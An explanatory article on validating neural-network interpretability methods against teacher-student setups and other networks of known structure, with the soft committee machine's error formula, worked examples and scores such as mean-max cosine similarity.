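# Testing interpretability methods on neural networks whose internal structure is known

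## Why interpretability needs networks with known structure

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Its methods describe what the network's parts do. These descriptions are hard to check because the parts are produced by training, and no specification of them exists. Researchers therefore also test the methods on networks whose internal structure they already know, and measure how much of that structure the methods find. The main test of this kind is the teacher-student experiment, in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network whose fixed weights the experimenter knows. The experimenter then compares the student's neurons with the teacher's.

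### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into another. Its basic unit is the neuron, which has a number called a weight for each of its inputs. The list of these weights is the neuron's weight vector. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, and in most networks applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, though some authors use that word for the sum itself. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

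Training usually begins with random weights. An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The loss usually depends only on the outputs, so it does not favour hidden neurons with a meaning that a person could name.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gives "past tense" and "character names" as examples from language models. Interpretation would be fairly easy if every feature had its own neuron, but neurons in language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature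 is then a direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons, and the directions overlap. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, a reading along its direction gives its full value, and a reading along either of the other directions gives a negative number, which an activation function can set to zero. This works as long as few features are present at once.

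Two methods for undoing superposition are common in this literature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct the activations at one point in a network as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that limiting the number of active entries will make each entry stand for one feature. A transcoder also has a large dictionary and a limit on active entries, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so it approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only re-describes activations.

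### The missing answer key

An SAE trained on a language model may return many thousands of features. To label one, a researcher or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and identifies what they have in common. Even an apt label doesn't show whether the language model uses the feature. Korznikov and colleagues point out that without known units to compare with, nobody can tell whether an SAE's features are real parts of the computation or by-products of how the method divides it up. They make the same complaint about circuits, which are groups of features that together produce some behaviour. A researcher can measure how well a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own, but this is only a proxy for correctness because the true circuit is unknown.

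Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features a network uses, because the dictionary was trained to reconstruct the network's activations. Readable labels are only somewhat stronger evidence. Text is full of topics and grammatical patterns, and a dictionary could learn these from the statistics of the activations even if the network's later layers don't use them.

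*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 openly available transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models. Some transcoder features closely track a single neuron in the layer that the transcoder imitates, and these tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random starting point. The others are much less stable. About 9,800 features in a dictionary of 32,000 had a close counterpart in a second training run, but only about 22,000 did in a dictionary of a million. The unstable features also poorly match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Yet transcoders detect readable patterns that single neurons miss. In a search for 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself in about three quarters of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none.

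The language model may have a feature for each of those phrases, or the transcoder may create features that the model lacks. Shabalin and Piotrowski lean towards scepticism about features that match no neuron, and their several lines of evidence support this view. But part of the comparison uses neurons as the standard, and researchers dispute whether neurons are the right units.

The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability could catch a model that gives a plausible answer for a bad reason, but only if the methods find the same mechanisms from run to run. Otherwise, an apparent fault in the model's reasoning may be noise. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, however, because a method could return the same wrong features every time.

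### Teachers and students

The teacher-student idea comes from the statistical physics of learning, a field that applied the mathematics of large disordered systems to neural networks. In the late 1980s, its standard model was the perceptron, a single neuron that gives a yes-or-no answer. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida mainly wanted to know the perceptron's storage capacity, as Zdeborova notes in lecture slides. This is the number of random inputs with random labels that it can fit. If a second perceptron supplies the labels instead, the examples follow a rule, and one can ask how many examples a learner needs to find it. Physicists call the second perceptron's hidden weights a "planted" configuration, according to the thesis *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021).

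*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) credits the framework to Gardner and Derrida's 1989 paper, *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*. Several groups probably share the credit. Lecture slides by Krzakala list Carnevali and Patarnello (1987) and Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989) alongside Gardner and Derrida, and in *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989), a perceptron infers its rule from noisy examples defined by a "reference perceptron".

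A perceptron has one weight vector, so comparing a student perceptron with its teacher means checking how close the two vectors are. Networks with a hidden layer have several vectors each, so we can also ask which student neuron corresponds to which teacher neuron. In 1995 Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, derived equations for a student and a teacher with any number of hidden neurons each. They wanted to predict the student's average error on new inputs and the effect of the learning rate (the size of the training steps), not to interpret the student. But the error depended only on the overlaps, the inner products between the neurons' weight vectors, so they had to follow those overlaps through training. In their example with three hidden neurons on each side, every student neuron aligned with a different teacher neuron. This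 alignment, called specialisation, is relevant to interpretability because an experimenter who has the teacher's weight vectors can measure directly how close the student's come to them. *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning* (2017) gives this benefit as a reason for using a teacher.

According to the 2021 thesis, machine-learning researchers paid almost no attention to this work at the time, and by the late 1990s physicists had largely stopped working in this direction. The teacher-student set-up is still in use. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) applies it to a quantum relative of the perceptron. As usual, the student has access to the teacher's labelled examples but not to its parameters. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher as the reference for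 a method that selects the most informative neurons of a hidden layer.

Engineers also use the terms "teacher" and "student" in knowledge distillation, where they train a small network to copy the outputs of a large one because the small one takes less compute to run. Distillation succeeds if the student performs nearly as well as the teacher, even if it produces its outputs by quite different means. A teacher-student experiment can use the same training procedure, but its purpose is to compare the networks' internals, and matching outputs are only a precondition. A student that matched the teacher's outputs by different means would therefore be the interesting case. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, distilled a layer of 8,192 neurons into one of 1,024 to find out where the old neurons had gone in the new layer.

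### Adopting features and reporting them

Suppose a student reproduces its teacher's outputs perfectly, and someone applies an interpretability method to the student and compares the result with the teacher. This comparison does not separate the question of whether training made the student adopt the teacher's features from the question of whether the method correctly reports what is inside the student.

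A student network can match its teacher's output exactly without having the same hidden neurons. In a made-up example, the teacher takes the number of adults and the number of children who visit a museum in a day, and outputs the total number of visitors. Its two hidden neurons have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so one counts adults, the other counts children, and the output is their sum. For simplicity, the neurons apply no further function to their weighted sums. A student with the same two weight vectors matches the teacher exactly, but so does a student whose hidden neurons both have the vector (½, ½). Each of those neurons computes half the total, so adding them gives the same output as the teacher for any numbers of adults and children.

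Gradient descent would produce a student very close to the one with the halves. If the output adds the two neurons, the loss depends only on the sum of their weight vectors, so every training step changes both vectors by the same amount. Two neurons that start near zero therefore stay near each other and, given enough varied examples, finish near (½, ½). The training loss is then practically zero, but the student has not learned the teacher's features. With exact halves, thirty adults and ten children give activations of 20 and 20, and so do ten adults and thirty children, so no method could recover the number of adults from this hidden layer.

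A method might still report a feature for adults and a feature for children, say because it picked up a pattern in the visitor data. Four combinations are possible:

| What the student's neurons compute | What the method reports | Matches the teacher? | True of the student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| adults; children | adults; children | yes | yes |
| adults; children | half the total, twice | no | no |
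| half the total, twice | adults; children | yes | no |
| half the total, twice | half the total, twice | no | yes |

The third row is the dangerous case because a false report gets a perfect score. In the fourth row, an accurate method fails the test because the student didn't learn the teacher's features. The teacher's features can be used to grade the method only after someone has established by other means that the student learned them.

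This example is extreme because its neurons are linear. In Saad and Solla's networks, the hidden neurons' activations level off for large sums, so student neurons that all compute the same thing can't fully match the teacher's output, and training eventually makes them differ. In other networks, students can either specialise or spread the teacher's features redundantly over many neurons. Jarvis and colleagues argue that the starting weights largely determine which happens.

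The literature on explaining single predictions makes a similar distinction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the properties that determine the correct answer in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. It judges explanations by the latter, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. By that standard, the report of half the total is correct for the student with the halves.

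Experimenters can also remove uncertainty about what the student learned. Mele and colleagues first built students by hand, giving each student neuron a teacher neuron's weight vector with a set amount of random deviation. They then moved on to trained students. To compare SAEs with transcoders, Korznikov and colleagues applied both methods to the network whose neurons served as the reference, without using a student.

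### Where known structure comes from

A reference commonly comes from one of four sources. The first is a fixed teacher, whose weights are known exactly but are often random and have no meaning in themselves. The second is planted features, which require no trained network. Researchers choose a set of directions, add up a few at a time to make artificial activations, and check whether an SAE recovers the directions. The third is a network compiled from an algorithm or trained to follow a specified circuit, so that researchers know which parts should do what. The fourth is a model trained on real data under a constraint that makes its neurons readable. Korznikov and colleagues use this approach because artificial activations and toy tasks involve no natural language, and it is unclear how far results from them carry over. Their Sparse Transformer is a small language model, trained on children's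 stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer of a certain type may be active at a time. The layer's output is a sum of 8 known vectors by design, but the readability of the neurons is an empirical finding, so this reference is "known" in a looser sense than a teacher's weights. *Pando* (2026) uses a still looser reference. It tests interpretability methods on models whose decisions should follow a known decision tree, which specifies what the model should answer but not which neurons produce the answer.

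## The teacher-student experiment, step by step

The standard experiment with a fixed teacher is Saad and Solla's. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) still use it, with small changes, in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*.

### The networks and the training loop

The experiment needs no data set. Each input ξ is a list of N numbers drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. All the structure in the task therefore comes from the teacher.

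The teacher has one hidden layer of M neurons. Neuron n has a weight vector Bₙ, and its weighted sum for the input ξ is the inner product yₙ = Bₙ·ξ. Saad and Solla then apply the function g(x) = erf(x/√2), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. For positive x, g(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls between −x and x, so g(1) is about 0.68 and g(2) about 0.95. The student has the same design, with K hidden neurons, weight vectors Jᵢ and weighted sums xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ. Each network's output is the plain sum of its hidden neurons' activations:

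teacher output = Σₙ g(Bₙ·ξ)

student output = Σᵢ g(Jᵢ·ξ)

Physicists call such a network a soft committee machine. Each hidden neuron is like a committee member with one vote, and the votes are "soft" because g can take any value between −1 and 1. The output weights, which an ordinary network would also learn, all stay at 1, so training changes only the vectors Jᵢ. Zhou and colleagues keep this restriction because it isolates how the hidden layer learns features.

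The experimenter can choose M and K separately. In *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla call the task realizable if K = M, over-realizable if K > M and unrealizable if K < M. Later authors usually call a student with K > M overparameterised.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a new input and compute the teacher's output for it.
2. Compute the student's output. The error on this input is half the squared difference between the two outputs.
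3. Add (η/N) δᵢ ξ to each student vector Jᵢ, where δᵢ = g′(xᵢ) × (teacher output − student output). Here η is the learning rate and g′(xᵢ) is the slope of g at xᵢ.
4. Discard the input.

Gradient descent on one randomly drawn example at a time is a form of stochastic gradient descent. If the student's output is too low, each neuron's weight vector moves towards the input, which raises the neuron's weighted sum for that input. The weight vectors of neurons on the flat ends of the S-curve barely move, because the slope there is close to zero.

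A student trained repeatedly on the same inputs could memorize them without learning the teacher's rule, which fresh inputs prevent. Each step then follows, on average, the gradient of the expected error over all possible inputs. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) gives this as the reason for studying this kind of training. Zhou and colleagues add that training on fresh inputs only approximates the training of image classifiers, which reuse their examples, but is close to current practice for large language models, where most inputs appear only once or twice.

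### From overlaps to the expected error

Three matrices summarise how the weight vectors relate to one another:

- **R** compares the student with the teacher. Its entry Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ is the overlap of student neuron i with teacher neuron n.
- **Q** compares the student with itself. Its entry Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ is the overlap of two student neurons, and the diagonal entry Qᵢᵢ is the squared length of one neuron's vector.
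- **T** compares the teacher with itself, with entries Tₙₘ = Bₙ·Bₘ.

T stays fixed while R and Q change as the student trains. Some papers, including *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019), divide every inner product by N because their individual weights have a typical size of 1. This only changes the units.

There are far fewer overlaps than weights. In one experiment by Mele and colleagues, the inputs had 100 entries, the teacher had 2 hidden neurons and the student had 10. That student has 1,000 trainable weights, but R, Q and T together have 78 distinct entries. With Gaussian inputs, those 78 numbers are enough to calculate the student's expected error, which physicists call the generalisation error.

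This is because an input affects the two outputs only through the K + M weighted sums, so one can average over the possible values of the sums instead of over all inputs. Each sum, and any linear combination of the sums, adds up independent Gaussian numbers with fixed coefficients, so the sums have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. That distribution is fully determined by its covariances, which here are the average products of pairs of sums.

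These covariances are the overlaps. The product xᵢyₙ is the sum of JᵢᵣBₙₛξᵣξₛ over all pairs of input entries r and s. The average of ξᵣξₛ is 1 if r and s are the same entry and 0 otherwise, so the average of xᵢyₙ is the sum of JᵢᵣBₙᵣ over r. This sum is Jᵢ·Bₙ, which is Rᵢₙ. The same calculation gives Q for two student neurons and T for two teacher neurons. Two students with the same R and Q therefore have the same expected error, even if their individual weights differ.

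For the error function there is also an explicit formula. Expanding the squared difference between the outputs leaves products of two activations at a time. If u and v are two weighted sums with variances a and b and covariance c, then

average of g(u)g(v) = (2/π) arcsin[ c / √((1 + a)(1 + b)) ]

A neuron with a weight vector of length 1 provides a quick check of the formula. Its activation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so its mean square is 1/3, which matches the formula's value, (2/π) arcsin(1/2) = 1/3. The check is useful because the supplement by Goldt and colleagues and the appendix by Jarvis and colleagues both print this average with 1/π in front instead of 2/π, which would give 1/6. The full error formula in the Goldt supplement has the right factor.

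Adding up all the pairs, with the ½ from the definition of the error, gives Saad and Solla's result:

expected error = (1/π) { Σᵢₖ arcsin[ Qᵢₖ / √((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Qₖₖ)) ] + Σₙₘ arcsin[ Tₙₘ / √((1 + Tₙₙ)(1 + Tₘₘ)) ] − 2 Σᵢₙ arcsin[ Rᵢₙ / √((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Tₙₙ)) ] }

The sums run over all ordered pairs, so each pair of different neurons within the student or within the teacher counts twice. Larger overlaps between student and teacher lower the error, but the Q terms offset part of this reduction if the student neurons have long weight vectors or are similar to one another.

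### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose the teacher and the student have two hidden neurons each (M = K = 2), and B₁ and B₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. T then has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each diagonal entry contributes arcsin(1/2) = π/6 to the formula, so the teacher's part is π/3 for every student, or 1/3 after dividing by π.

A silent student, whose weight vectors are both zero, has only zeros in R and Q. Its error is therefore 1/3.

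Now give both student neurons the same vector, 0.408(B₁ + B₂), where 0.408 stands for 1/√6. The vector B₁ + B₂ has squared length 2, so every entry of Q is (1/6) × 2 = 1/3. Every entry of R is 0.408. Each of the four Q terms is the arcsine of (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4. Each of the four R terms is the arcsine of 0.408/√((4/3) × 2) = 0.408/1.633, which is also 1/4. The error is

(1/π) { 4 arcsin(1/4) + π/3 − 8 arcsin(1/4) } = 1/3 − (4/π) arcsin(1/4)

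Since arcsin(1/4) is about 0.2527, this comes to 0.3333 − 0.3217, or about 0.012.

A specialised student has J₁ = B₁ and J₂ = B₂. All three matrices are then equal, and the formula gives an error of π/3 + π/3 − 2π/3 = 0. Swapping the two student neurons also gives an error of 0, because the output is a sum that doesn't depend on their order.

A student can also be half right, with J₁ = B₁ and J₂ = 0. Q and R then each have one nonzero entry, equal to 1, and the error is (1/π)(π/6 + π/3 − π/3) = 1/6.

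| Student | J₁ | J₂ | Expected error | Share of the teacher's output variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0% |
| Half right | B₁ | 0 | 0.167 | 50% |
| Averaged | 0.408(B₁ + B₂) | 0.408(B₁ + B₂) | 0.012 | 96.5% |
| Specialised | B₁ | B₂ | 0 | 100% |

The averaged student explains almost all of the variance in the teacher's output, yet neither of its neurons is more similar to one teacher neuron than to the other. The half-right student contains an exact copy of a teacher neuron but has about fourteen times the error. So a student can have a small error without any specialisation, and ranking these two by error alone would put the averaged student first.

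The averaged student does so well because its two neurons compute a function of y₁ + y₂, and the teacher's output depends mostly on that total. Like the museum student, it has lost the difference between y₁ and y₂. An input with y₁ = y₂ = 1 and an input with y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 0 both have a total of 2. The averaged student outputs 1.17 for both, while the teacher outputs 1.37 for one and 0.95 for the other. The remaining error is small enough that an experimenter with noisy measurements or little patience could easily overlook it.

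Real training also reaches the averaged student. Saad and Solla showed that with a small learning rate and K = M, gradient descent first brings the student close to a point where every entry of Q is 1/(2K − 1) and every entry of R is 1/√(K(2K − 1)). For K = 2, these are the values used above, 1/3 and 0.408. For K = 3, their equations give an error of 0.0203 at this point, compared with 0.5 for a silent student. In their simulation with three neurons in each network, the error stayed on a plateau for a long time before small initial differences between the student's neurons grew and the student specialised. If training stopped on the plateau, the student's outputs would be nearly correct, but none of its neurons would correspond to a particular teacher neuron.

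### Reading the overlap matrices

Each row of R lists one student neuron's overlaps with all the teacher neurons, and each column lists one teacher neuron's overlaps with all the student neurons. If two networks of equal width match one-to-one, every row and every column has one large entry. These entries may lie off the diagonal because the student's neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so Saad and Solla renumber the neurons to put the large entries on it.

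If the student has spare neurons, Q becomes as important as R. For example, suppose the teacher has two perpendicular neurons of length 1 and the student has five neurons. In the cleanest possible solution, R has two entries equal to 1 and eight zeros, and Q has two ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Two student neurons have each copied a teacher neuron, and the other three are silent. Jarvis and colleagues take the density of Q to indicate how many student neurons are active, and the density of R to indicate whether the active ones represent teacher neurons in a targeted way (sparse R) or redundantly (dense R).

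Goldt and colleagues trained students of this size and plotted the final matrices. With the error function and fixed output weights, the student was clearly specialised. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes the same outcome for soft committee machines, where the number of student neurons that specialise equals the number of neurons in the teacher. With ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, Goldt and colleagues found dense matrices, in which every student neuron overlapped with some teacher neuron.

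Some students fall between these patterns. When Goldt and colleagues also trained the output weights of a five-neuron student with error-function activations, two of its neurons aligned with one teacher neuron, with overlaps of about 0.85, and the other three aligned with the second. Each row of R had one large entry, so every student neuron had a clear counterpart, but Q was dense because the copies overlapped with one another. This student is specialised in the loose sense but fails the stricter definition because none of its surplus neurons fell silent. Seeing this in R requires checking its columns as well as its rows.

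A single entry of R is hard to interpret because it grows with both the length of the student's vector and its alignment with the teacher's. Scores based on cosine similarity remove the effect of length. Differences between entries in the same row are more informative. *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* measures specialisation as R − S, where R is now the overlap of a student neuron with its own teacher neuron and S is its overlap with each of the others. In the two-neuron example, this difference is 0 for the averaged student and 1 for the specialised one.

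We can also use Q and R to calculate how much of a student neuron's weight vector lies outside the teacher's directions. If the teacher's vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the sum of the squared entries in row i of R is the squared length of the part of Jᵢ that can be built from teacher vectors. Subtracting this sum from Qᵢᵢ gives the squared length of the remainder. For the averaged student, the remainder is 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0, so the student is entirely a mixture of teacher directions. In Saad and Solla's simulations, the remainder on the plateau was above zero, grew with the learning rate, and accounted for the extra error there.

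### What makes the analysis exact

With Gaussian inputs, the error formula is exact for any student with fixed weights and any number of input entries. With other inputs, the overlaps may not be enough to determine the error. Suppose each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, which still gives mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron with a weight of 1 on one entry and 0 on the rest has a weighted sum of +1 or −1, so its mean squared activation is 0.68², or about 0.47. A neuron that spreads the same total squared weight evenly over thousands of entries has an almost Gaussian sum and a mean squared activation of about 0.33. The formula gives the same value for both neurons because both weight vectors have length 1, and that value is wrong for the first neuron.

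Goldt and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images of handwritten digits, and the student's final error depended on the number of surplus neurons in the same way as before. This is encouraging, but the result concerns the error, not how well the student's neurons match the teacher's. Jarvis and colleagues list Gaussian inputs as one limitation of their study because real data are much more complex.

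Fixed output weights simplify the formula but are not essential to it. If the output weights can vary, each arcsine term is multiplied by the output weights of its two neurons, and the result is still exact. However, the meaning of R and Q changes, because a student neuron could match a teacher neuron perfectly but contribute nothing to the output if its output weight is zero. An experimenter who trains both layers therefore has to inspect the output weights alongside the matrices.

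The restriction to one hidden layer is harder to lift. The error splits into terms for pairs of neurons only because the output is a sum of hidden activations. A second hidden layer would apply another curved function to mixtures of those activations, which are no longer Gaussian, so the arcsine formula would not apply. Neurons would also be harder to compare. A second-layer neuron's weights apply to the first-layer neurons of its own network, so its inner product with a teacher neuron's vector means little unless the two first layers already match. Zhou and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

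Saad and Solla also used the overlaps to predict the course of training, and for this they needed a large N. Taking the inner product of the update in step 3 with Bₙ shows that one example changes Rᵢₙ by (η/N) δᵢyₙ. If N is large, each change is tiny and the random variation between examples averages out. With α for the number of examples divided by N, and angle brackets for an average over inputs, the overlaps then follow the equations

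dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢxₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

The last term appears because both student vectors move along the same input. These averages involve only the weighted sums, so they depend only on the current overlaps. One can therefore solve the equations without simulating a network.

Goldt and colleagues proved that over any fixed interval of α, the expected gap between the real overlaps and this solution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Their proof requires a bounded activation function with bounded first and second derivatives, so it covers the error function but not ReLU. In their test with 784 input entries, a single training run agreed very well with the equations.

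The method requires K² + KM equations, so it suits narrow networks. Zhou and colleagues study networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The number of overlaps then grows without limit, so they track the distribution of the overlaps instead of each one separately.

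## Scores for matching learned units to known ones

An experimenter can read the overlap matrices by eye if each network has two or three neurons. With thousands of neurons, researchers need a score, a single number that measures how well the learned units match the reference units. The same scores apply whether the learned units are a student's neurons or the dictionary entries of an SAE or transcoder.

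### What a score should ignore

Renumbering a network's hidden neurons leaves its output unchanged, so a score shouldn't depend on their order. The activation function determines whether the score should also ignore the sign and length of each neuron's weight vector.

The error function is odd, meaning that g(−x) = −g(x). If the output weights can vary, reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and its output weight does not change the network's output, so a score should treat J and −J as equal. In a soft committee machine the output weights stay at 1, so a neuron with a reversed weight vector contributes to the output with the wrong sign. The length of the weight vector also matters for the error function. A student neuron's weight vector 2B₁ has exactly the right direction, but the neuron outputs 0.95 where the teacher neuron outputs 0.68.

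With ReLU, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming and output weights changes the network's output, but doubling the incoming weights and halving the output weight doesn't, so the length of the incoming vector is arbitrary.

Studies of sparse dictionaries differ on whether to count a direction and its opposite as the same unit. In most SAEs the coefficients can't be negative, so a dictionary entry and its opposite are different features. Yet *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations, ignores the sign when it compares directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron of a language model as two units, because these neurons can have large positive or large negative activations.

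### Cosine similarity in two directions

Most scores start from the cosine similarity between a learned vector J and a reference vector B:

cos(J, B) = J·B / (|J| |B|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the notation of the overlap matrices, the cosine for student neuron i and teacher neuron n is Rᵢₙ/√(QᵢᵢTₙₙ).

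With M reference vectors and K learned vectors, there are M × K cosines to summarise. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) did this with the mean-max cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS = (1/M) Σₙ maxᵢ cos(Jᵢ, Bₙ)

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average, over reference vectors, of each one's cosine similarity to its closest learned vector. It doesn't depend on the order of the units. It also works when the numbers of reference and learned vectors differ, because learned vectors that aren't the closest match to any reference vector don't affect the score.

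For the same reason, MMCS can't reveal that a method has invented units. The reverse score can, because it starts from the learned vectors:

reverse MMCS = (1/K) Σᵢ maxₙ cos(Jᵢ, Bₙ)

MMCS is like recall in information retrieval, the share of relevant items that a search finds, while reverse MMCS is like precision, the share of search results that are relevant. The two scores can differ widely, so a report has to state which direction it measured, as *Group-SAE* (2024) stresses for comparisons between two SAEs.

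Both directions let one unit be the best match for several others. A one-to-one assignment prevents this by pairing each reference vector with a different learned vector. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairs with the largest total cosine without trying every possible assignment, and the score is the average cosine of those pairs. *SynthSAEBench* uses this algorithm and calls the score the "mean correlation coefficient", although it is an average of absolute cosines.

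*On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) instead pairs units greedily, starting with the largest inner product. This is simpler but can miss the best assignment. Suppose B₁ has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two learned vectors, and B₂ has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1 with the same vectors. The greedy method takes the 0.9 and is left with the 0.1, for an average cosine of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm takes the 0.8 and the 0.85, for an average of 0.825.

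### Small test cases

These scores are easiest to judge on cases where the right answer is obvious. Let the reference vectors be B₁ and B₂, which are perpendicular and have length 1, and let C be a direction perpendicular to both. The last column of the table gives the uniqueness score from *SynthSAEBench*, which is the number of different reference vectors that appear as best matches, divided by the number of learned vectors.

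| Learned vectors | MMCS | Reverse MMCS | One-to-one | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₁, B₂ (exact copies) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B₁, B₁ (a duplicate, with B₂ missing) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₁, B₁, B₂ (a surplus duplicate) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B₁, B₂, C (an invented unit) | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9B₁ + 0.44C, 0.9B₁ − 0.44C, B₂ (B₁ split in two) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| B₁ + B₂, B₁ + B₂ (the same blend twice) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

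The surplus duplicate gets the maximum on every cosine score. That is acceptable if the question is only whether the student contains the teacher's neurons, but the stricter definition of specialisation requires surplus neurons to become inactive. Uniqueness drops to 0.67 for the duplicate, the invented unit and the split feature. The cosines between the learned vectors distinguish these cases. The most similar pair has a cosine of 1 for the duplicate, 0.62 for the split feature and 0 for the invented unit. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses the similarity of each entry to its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary as a rough indicator of splitting.

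The last row is the averaged student from the worked example with two neurons. Each learned vector has a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.707, with both teacher vectors, so MMCS is 0.707 even though neither learned neuron has specialised. Someone who saw only this number might conclude that the student had mostly recovered the teacher's neurons. A student whose neurons are B₁ + C and B₂ + D, where D is another unrelated direction, also scores 0.707, but it has a noisy copy of each teacher neuron.

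The difference R − S described earlier separates these students by comparing the matches with the alternatives. It is zero for the blend and positive for the noisy copies. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, take a similar difference across students. They trained a network with two sets of weights on two alternating tasks, each with its own teacher. Their specialisation measure is a teacher's alignment with its own student minus its alignment with the other student, averaged over both teachers. If the students are identical, it is zero however well they match the teachers. Uniqueness also detects the exact blend, but a small change to the vectors can hide the blend from this measure. Tilting one of the two vectors by one degree towards B₁ and the other by one degree towards B₂ raises uniqueness from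 0.5 to 1, while MMCS only rises to 0.72.

### Matching incoming and outgoing weights

In a transformer layer, each neuron has an incoming vector, which determines the inputs it responds to, and an outgoing vector, which it adds to the layer's output. Korznikov and colleagues call these the key and the value, and calculate MMCS separately for each. In principle, learned units could score well on both while pairing keys with the wrong values. Suppose the reference neurons have keys k₁ and k₂ and values v₁ and v₂, and the learned units combine k₁ with v₂ and k₂ with v₁. Every key and value then has a perfect match, but both units produce the wrong output for the inputs they respond to.

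Shabalin and Piotrowski exclude this by counting a transcoder feature as a match only if its incoming and outgoing vectors both have a cosine above a threshold, usually 0.7, with those of the same neuron. To see what happens without the requirement on incoming weights, they selected 301 feature-neuron pairs whose outgoing vectors had a cosine of at least 0.8, and let the incoming cosine range from 0.3 to 1. For the 238 pairs whose feature fired often enough, they used the AUC to measure how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the feature was active. The AUC is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the feature fires than on a random token where it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

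The median was 0.977, but 29% of the pairs fell below 0.7. That share depends on how the pairs were sampled, so it isn't an estimate for transcoder features in general. The breakdown by incoming cosine is more useful. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median was 0.22 for incoming cosines between 0.3 and 0.5, 0.32 between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.96 between 0.7 and 0.85. A close match of outgoing weights alone is therefore weak evidence about when a feature fires, and an incoming cosine threshold near 0.7 was a good choice for these pairs.

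### The score of random vectors

Each term of MMCS is the highest of many cosines, so even random vectors score above zero. The chance level depends on the number of learned vectors and the number of dimensions.

Take a fixed direction in 256 dimensions and a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's 256 components add up to 1, and no direction is special, so its squared cosine with the fixed direction averages 1/256. The cosine itself averages 0, so its standard deviation is √(1/256) = 0.0625, and its distribution is close to a bell curve. A cosine of 0.24 is almost four standard deviations from the mean and would be very unlikely for a single vector. But the largest of 8,192 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.80 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best match is therefore 3.80 × 0.0625, or about 0.24. (The exact distribution has slightly thinner tails and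 gives 0.235.)

*[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* sets out the full distribution. If F(x) is the probability that one random cosine is at most x, the probability that the best of K independent ones is at most x is F(x)ᴷ. The same reasoning gives these averages for other sizes:

| Random learned vectors | Dimensions | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.15 |
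| 3,200 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 8,192 | 128 | 0.33 |
| 8,192 | 256 | 0.24 |
| 2,560 | 2,560 | 0.07 |

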